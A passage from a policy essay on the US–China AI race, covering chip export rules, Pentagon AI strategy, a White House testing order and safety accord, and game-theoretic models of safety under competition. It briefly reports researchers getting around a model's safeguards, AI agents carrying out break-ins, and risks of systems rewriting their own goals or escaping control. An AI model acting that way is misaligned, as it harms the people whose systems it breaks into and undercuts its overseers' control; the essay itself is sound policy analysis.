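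Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip is harder to reconcile with an all-out race. After Washington approved sales in January 2026, Chinese authorities told AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the country's own chip industry. A government that expected the next few months to decide the race would surely have let companies buy the chips. China might still be preparing for a longer race in which it makes its own chips.

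However, the Chinese government's goals matter less than this debate suggests. A Chinese company that only wants to sell a better coding assistant still has to improve its general models. If American companies stopped, it could pass them even if no one in Beijing wanted superintelligence. The government's goals would matter more for how China responded and whether it put public money and pooled chips behind an attempt to lead.

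### The Chinese reply to calls for a slowdown

By December 2026 Altman and Amodei had both written that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said the slowdown had hurt his company competitively. Several senior Chinese experts responded on December 2 at a governance forum in Hong Kong.

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has kept innovating under strict safety rules, and called for mandatory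 incident reporting.

The Free Press Journal reported that Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which leaves more room for limits than the headlines implied. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which could cover some of the same systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, Gao's narrow rule would be hard to apply without slowing some ordinary development.

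These men advise the government but don't speak for it. Still, their remarks support Bessent's prediction that China won't pause, at least when the request comes from American companies and offers nothing in return. The remarks are much weaker evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, since someone who wanted AI mainly for factories and hospitals could have said the same.

If American developers slowed sharply for a year or more and Chinese developers did not, China would probably come close to catching up and might eventually lead. On most estimates, the US would still be ahead after a delay of a month or two. For any slowdown to give China the lead, the gap would have to be smaller, and China's industry more independent, than the evidence shows.

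Several people in Washington told Qian that the US should first get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer.

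## How the argument has shaped policy in Washington and Beijing

American officials have used competition with China to defend both restricting chip sales and allowing them. Saying that a policy will help win the race does not by itself show why they chose it. It is stronger evidence if they gave that reason before deciding and gave something up for it. Sometimes they wanted the policy for other reasons and used the race to justify it. At other times they put part of the US lead at risk because another worry was more urgent.

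| American policy | Likely role of the race argument |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Caused them, along with military concerns |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | Justified it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Caused some measures, justified others |
| Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 | Mostly justified them |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Caused it |
| H200 chip sales, January 2026 | Justified them |
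| Order on testing before release, June 2026 | Overridden, but probably shortened the tests |
| Shutdown of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Overridden |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Partly overridden, but helped keep it voluntary |
| Rule on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | Probably caused it |

### Fewer rules at home

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump repealed a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Three days later he signed a replacement that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance. The White House called Biden's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, according to Abiri.

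The Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The passage did not mention China. DeepSeek happened to release its R1 model on the day of the repeal, months after the party had made the decision. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, still presented R1 as proof that Trump had been right to drop an order that held American companies back "without asking whether China would do the same".

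The Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Some of its measures follow from that, such as building data centres faster and exporting more American technology. Others have little to do with China. For example, Arbel and Tokson note that the plan calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, which seems unlikely to help the United States win a race.

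People in China noticed the plan's first line. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, even though many senators talk about beating China.

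Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with "global AI dominance", according to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*. It also told officials to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. The order could not repeal state laws, so companies still had to obey them.

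Competition with China was probably not the main reason for the campaign to override state AI laws, though a patchwork of rules could slow companies down a little. A company that sells in 50 states has a good commercial reason to want one set of rules, whatever China does. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI complained that a patchwork would undermine American leadership. Trump's order also objected to "ideological bias" in state laws, which is a domestic issue.

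### Speed at the Pentagon

The race argument has most clearly changed what officials do at the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In his strategy memorandum for the department, dated January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth claims that slowness is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Suppliers must be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth includes testing and certification among the possible barriers.

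The board may therefore waive a test even if an officer wants another month to carry it out. The memorandum does not name China, but it repeatedly describes military AI as a race and makes speed one measure of a project's success.

A later strategy applies the same trade-off to AI on warships and with Marine units, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Those systems must work when an enemy jams communications, which is also when correcting them from elsewhere would be hardest.

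But Hegseth was willing to give up access to a leading model rather than accept limits on its use. His memorandum also demanded models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterwards, the company announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws.

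### Racing China and selling it chips

Before the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in a speech that the US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. The new rules followed from that aim and reduced American companies' sales. Officials also wanted the rules because they worried about Chinese weapons and human rights abuses.

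Some of Trump's advisers also saw a race with China but reached the opposite conclusion about chips. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent human-level AI a "distraction". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Whether selling chips to China helps the US win depends on that definition. Under Sacks's, every chip that Nvidia sells there is a small gain for the US, but if winning means being first to build AI that can improve itself, the same chip helps China.

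In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and the US government would take 25% of the revenue. That share gave Washington a financial reason to allow the sales, unrelated to staying ahead in AI, and Nvidia wanted them too. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own, but this sounds more like a defence of the sales than their cause.

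Trade also took priority over technological rivalry in another case. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least 50% owned by firms already on it. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Trump's officials suspended this control as part of a truce over tariffs and rare earths, although Biden's officials had refused to trade export controls for progress on AI safety.

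The administration tightened its rules again in November 2026, this time to cover rented chips. Earlier rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but did not clearly stop them from renting them in Malaysia or Singapore, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands, so the rule could stop serious training on rented chips unless Washington grants licences.

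Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule was due to take effect on November 19, so they have until about February 17, 2027. Sellers also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

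The Commerce Department issued the rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement within the government (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Commerce had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting computing power, and it had backed a bill to give it authority over such rentals. A data centre could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

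Scott Bessent's Treasury helped write a new chip control while he was leading the talks with China, and the Commerce Department released it a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The race argument is the most likely reason for the rule, because it costs American companies business and was bound to annoy Beijing before a friendly summit. Trump could still trade the rule away later, as he did with the blacklist rule.

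### When security and voters came first

The alarm about Mythos led to the administration's order on testing new models. An early draft would have made the tests mandatory, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. By May 2026 officials had settled on a voluntary version.

Trump called off the signing on May 21, a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he didn't want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to PBS News' *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). Attendance may have been another reason, since some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not make it.

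Trump signed the AI executive order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked draft from May. One important change gave the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, instead of 90. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Politico called the shorter period a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

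The order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. The agency bases its decision on classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order also says that nothing in the section on this process authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

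A week later, Sacks said America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could lose it that lead, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). On his figures, the original 90-day wait would have used up a third to a half of the lead. Worry about China probably helped to shorten the tests, though it did not stop the order.

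It is hard to tell how thorough the tests are because the administration kept the details of the framework confidential. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the much more drastic step of telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days.

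Rasser traces the order to Amazon researchers, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Bessent, and Lutnick's letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Lutnick relied on an export law, although a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives a copy of it. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

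A government that believed every month counted would be reluctant to take two of its country's best models offline. The ban on foreign employees may have slowed Anthropic's research as well as its sales. Lutnick's letter cut off America's allies as well as China, although he could have argued that he was keeping a dangerous technology from foreigners. Rasser points out that the administration had rejected ordinary regulation, which left it with only drastic measures when a problem came up. He wants Congress to create an agency that could test claims that a technology is dangerous and choose a milder remedy.

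Trump accepted some general safety measures on September 29, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord calls for four layers of checks, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

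Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formal self-regulation. The text does allow that turning the measures into law may make sense one day.

At a December 3 meeting, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing either date.

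Trump had earlier dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a hoax. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* connects Trump's change of tone to the November elections and to a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents. More than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac University that they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. But Trump's wish to stay ahead of China helped keep the Accord voluntary. That week he told industry executives that America had "a very big lead" and would keep it (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology's risks*).

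Clayton's task force has to balance the same aims. Under its charter, it must plan for AI threats "while preventing overregulation", according to Arab News. Its report is due around the end of January, about when the companies' controls should be in place.

### Who promotes the argument

Companies have used the race argument to ask for money as well as lighter rules. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan, according to Transformer, and gave beating China as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

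In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out large models instead of risky uses. The firm later joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in launching a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies it thinks would help China gain "global AI superiority".

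People who want stricter chip controls have backers too. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research groups that influenced Biden's policy and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Anthropic supports tight chip controls, and in 2025 it asked the Trump administration to "identify and eliminate" barriers to rapid AI deployment.

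None of this shows that officials are insincere. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China, and officials have less reason to posture when they won't be named. Biden's chip controls also hurt Nvidia, which suggests that his officials weren't just repeating what the industry told them. Belief and financial interest are harder to separate in Trump's team, where several senior advisers came from companies and funds that invest in AI. Lobbyists probably have the most influence on officials who already fear China.

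Voters seem less persuaded by the race argument. But the Quinnipiac result cannot show whether people would want weaker rules if they thought China might overtake the US. To find out, a pollster would have to describe the same rule to two randomly chosen groups, warn only one of them about China, and compare the answers.

### What Beijing is afraid of losing

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest, but they worry most about depending on foreign technology. In 2018 Xi told the Party's Politburo to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he told it that China had to master high-end chips and basic software. China's planning agency talks about AI less like a weapon, comparing it in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine and electricity.

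China's July 2023 rules for generative AI are the best evidence that fear of falling behind has softened its regulation. An earlier draft would have required companies to get a licence before launching any service and to make sure its output was true. The government dropped both requirements. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri agrees that competition shaped the rules, but cautions that Beijing debates policy in private, so outsiders have to infer its motives from the changes.

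The Chinese government did not relax its political controls. Companies that offer AI to the public still have to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". They must also keep their chatbots from criticising the Party, even if they are months behind OpenAI.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. In July 2026 the committee that wrote it also published a guide to using AI agents securely, and in September it published a draft guide to developing them, The Indian Express reported. Neither guide is mandatory. Beijing may be sparing its developers the burden of binding rules, but Chinese regulators also often test guidance before making it law.

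China has been working on a general AI law for years without much urgency. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024. For 2025, it planned only to continue work on AI legislation. In October 2025, the legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Because it covers both development and security, officials can later emphasize either one without changing the law.

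Beijing also has technology it wants to keep. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that, until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

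The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. Foreigners can also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. China is therefore trying to protect some of its technology without stopping the rest of the world from using its AI.

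## What models of a technology race predict about safety

Critics of the race argument say that competition makes AI more dangerous because each side cuts corners to keep up. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have modeled that claim mathematically since at least 2013. Their models show what would have to be true for competition to reduce safety, though they cannot show how the United States and China actually behave. A few of the results go against common sense.

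### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose that each country can either hold back its AI development or race. The payoffs below are only illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| US | China | Prisoner's dilemma (US, China) | Stag hunt (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Holds back | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
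| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Neither country has much reason to keep a promise to hold back unless it would be punished for breaking it.

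The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other. Suppose holding back is worth 4 to the US if China also holds back and 0 if China races, while racing is worth 3 if China holds back and 2 if China races. If p is the chance that China holds back, the US can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is therefore better only when p is above two-thirds. An American official who thought China was 60% likely to hold back should race, even though both countries would do better if neither did.

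### Which game AI resembles

The answer depends mainly on what a country gets by racing alone. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma above includes a catastrophe that hits both countries, with a 20% chance if one races and a 30% chance if both do. The catastrophe leaves each country D points worse off than losing the race would.

Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2D, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint once D is more than 1. If the rival is racing, joining in is worth 0.7 − 0.3D and holding back is worth −0.2D, so racing is better until D reaches 7. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when D is below 1 and a stag hunt when it is between 1 and 7. Above 7, each country should hold back whatever the other does. For comparison, winning instead of losing is worth 4 points.

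*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same three outcomes in a fuller model, plus a fourth in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most likely when the two countries are nearly level and the winner gains a lot. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier, since neither country can be confident of winning.

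A model of a technology race that leaves out catastrophe produces a prisoner's dilemma almost automatically. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula omits loss of control, so slowing down can only reduce a country's security. The paper leaves it out because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. Officials may well think this way, but the omission determines the model's result in advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation, and arrives at a stag hunt. Similarly, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

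*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, and starts from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it finished. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would threaten the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power at home. The paper concludes that both countries should prefer that nobody builds it.

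The models also show why a government might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the US thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The US will then go ahead, because stopping looks riskier. An agreement that cut the 20% chance to below 10% would make stopping the better choice.

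The strength of the conclusion depends on the payoffs. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. Two entries in the printed table seem to be swapped, but if the payoffs follow their description of the game, a country does better by holding back when the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. In the stag hunt above, that chance had to be more than two in three. The argument is also weaker against someone who does not expect a decisive advantage and only wants to avoid being a year behind in cyber defence.

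Two governments that both prefer restraint can still end up racing, because what one does to protect itself makes the other feel less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. In a 1978 article that Katzke and Futerman cite, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the weapons for each look alike. AI that finds software flaws fits the second condition, because the same model can help repair a power grid's software or break into it. Beijing could see an American model like Mythos as preparation for an attack even if Washington wanted only to protect its banks.

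### Racing to the Precipice

Countries can also race with more or less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be:

1. Each team has a capability, c.
2. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so each bit of safety costs an equal bit of speed.
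4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same ratio as L/D in the earlier expected-cost example.

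Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

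The leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so its safety level is Δ/e (its lead divided by the enmity) or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% at an enmity of 1, 60% at 0.5 and zero at 0.2. The follower never builds anything in this model, but the leader cuts corners because the follower might.

The model's equivalent of a three-month lead depends on how long complete safety would delay the leader. If the delay is a year, the lead is 0.25, and the risk is 75% at an enmity of 1 and 50% at 0.5. If the delay is only the three to six days that Astral Codex Ten estimated for safety rules, the lead far exceeds it and the risk is zero. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which suggests that tests alone would not make AI safe. The relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival, which for an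 American company is usually another American company.

### What rivals know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
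|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks when a rival is close. Public knowledge can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the last row shows.

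*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is more favourable to openness. In its model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. According to the paper, a country that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

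Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give another reason for openness. Developers in their model can watch each other and respond, so a developer that secretly speeds up gains more the longer its new AI systems stay hidden. At some levels of danger, restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. The case for secrecy in Armstrong's model probably applies less to the United States and China, because they can react to each other, while his teams choose their safety level only once.

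Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. In Armstrong's model, with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when teams know no one's capability, from 33% to 67% when they know only their own, and from 42% to 67% when they know everyone's. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (a high μ). In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

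*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. A model of only the United States and China may therefore understate the pressure to race, since several companies within each country also compete with one another.

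### Safer technology and closer races

Safety research can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that learn about a technology over time. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer one, or wait. A disaster harms both countries.

In one example, enmity is low and one country is behind. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it, both countries wait at first. If the chance is below about 17%, both use it immediately. An improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17% to just below can raise the overall risk, because the countries stop being careful. Further improvements reduce the risk again.

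*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder version of this effect among competing AI companies. In its model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their original pace. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster pace cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

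A close race can be less dangerous than a lopsided one. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high and the country behind has a real chance of winning, it cuts corners to catch up, and the danger falls if it succeeds in catching up. When enmity is moderate or the follower has little chance, it waits, and catching up raises the danger. China, a few months behind with models that people use for serious work, looks more like a follower with a real chance. Whether it would cut corners would then depend largely on how much it fears an American victory.

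Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, think a close race is a good reason for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might want to run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. They accept that a lead could become more valuable as it grows, particularly if AI speeds up its own development, but reply that the first steps ahead are then worth the least and an equally advanced rival can match them. This supports making a deal, but it does not change what each runner should do without one.

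### Racing when the danger builds over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers can change speed at any moment, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g. A developer that gets ahead of what is safe risks a disaster that ends both developers' profits. Each developer's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

In the model, whether racing lasts depends on the rate at which disaster would strike in a race. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, and developers can settle into keeping pace with safety research. Between these two cut-offs, either can last, much as in a stag hunt. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

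In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier because a developer gains less from racing when the safe limit is rising almost as fast. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a safer technology gave countries a reason to use it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

To estimate how much a race might speed up AI development, Gan models three companies advancing from AI that can do machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The inputs for the racing case, 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose that speed, then calculates that a common rule on how much compute goes into research would extend the time to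 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

The model is more useful for separating two causes of the risk. Each company wants the prize for arriving early, and each counts only the third of the danger it creates that falls on itself. The chance of catastrophe would be 12% if arriving early won no prize, and 33% if each company had to count all the danger its work adds.

Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it checks safety without limiting speed. Requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5% would still lower the chance of catastrophe substantially, to about 54%, even though the companies would race harder.

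A rule shared by countries could also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, notes that compute keeps growing while countries pause. The longer a pause lasts, the faster a country could pull ahead if it secretly broke the agreement.

### When competition does not reduce safety

A large lead improves safety in several of these models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity takes every precaution. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower with no real chance of winning stops taking risks. These results give some support to Anthropic's argument that a bigger American lead would make caution easier. But policies that widen the lead, such as chip controls, could also increase enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader takes no more precautions than before.

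Low enmity between competitors reduces risk even when the race is close. Stafford and colleagues find that most factors in their model can raise or lower the risk, but more enmity never lowers it.

Competition could improve safety if careful developers built better products. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's safety from its capability to get its score, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise assumes that work on alignment slows progress. If safety added to the score instead, every team in their model would choose complete safety. That assumption is realistic for some kinds of safety, because an army has little use for a drone that attacks its own side and a bank will not buy an agent that loses its money. It is less realistic when safety means a six-month delay to study a danger that customers have never seen.

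Competition also does less damage when the harm falls mainly on whoever was careless, because that developer has more reason to take care. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by more than half when companies account for the full danger of their own work. Still, Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held even when a disaster hurt only the country that caused it. In that version, countries no longer rushed to stop a careless rival from acting first, but they still took risks to win.

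### Testing the assumptions

People take risks in an artificial race even when the harm would fall only on them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each unsafe choice also raised that player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

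Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%. A planned test of whether a higher maximum made players more careful found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

Among the other patterns in the 338 participants' choices, the clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, as would be expected in a race. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Of the two fullest versions of the analysis, only the one that accounted for a player's first choice found a statistically significant effect of the player's position, and that effect was barely significant. The players were also not running companies or governments.

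The important numbers in the models are mostly guesses. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. None of the modelers has measured enmity between the United States and China. Bessent's warning that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies a value close to 1, while Trump's willingness to sell China advanced chips implies a much lower one.

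Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety, but several other new models are little help in predicting whether competition reduces spending on safety. Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed of safety research, Gan fixes safety's share of compute at 5% in the main results, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate. In these three models, developers become less safe by moving too fast for safety research to keep up, so the only way they can invest less in safety is to delay less. A company could therefore spend more on safety every year and still fit the models' predictions.

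## What AI developers have done about safety under competition

AI companies have weakened some of their safety promises, citing competition as a reason. In 2026 they also began to slow their own work for safety. Anthropic did both. In February it dropped a commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and in November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### What outsiders can measure

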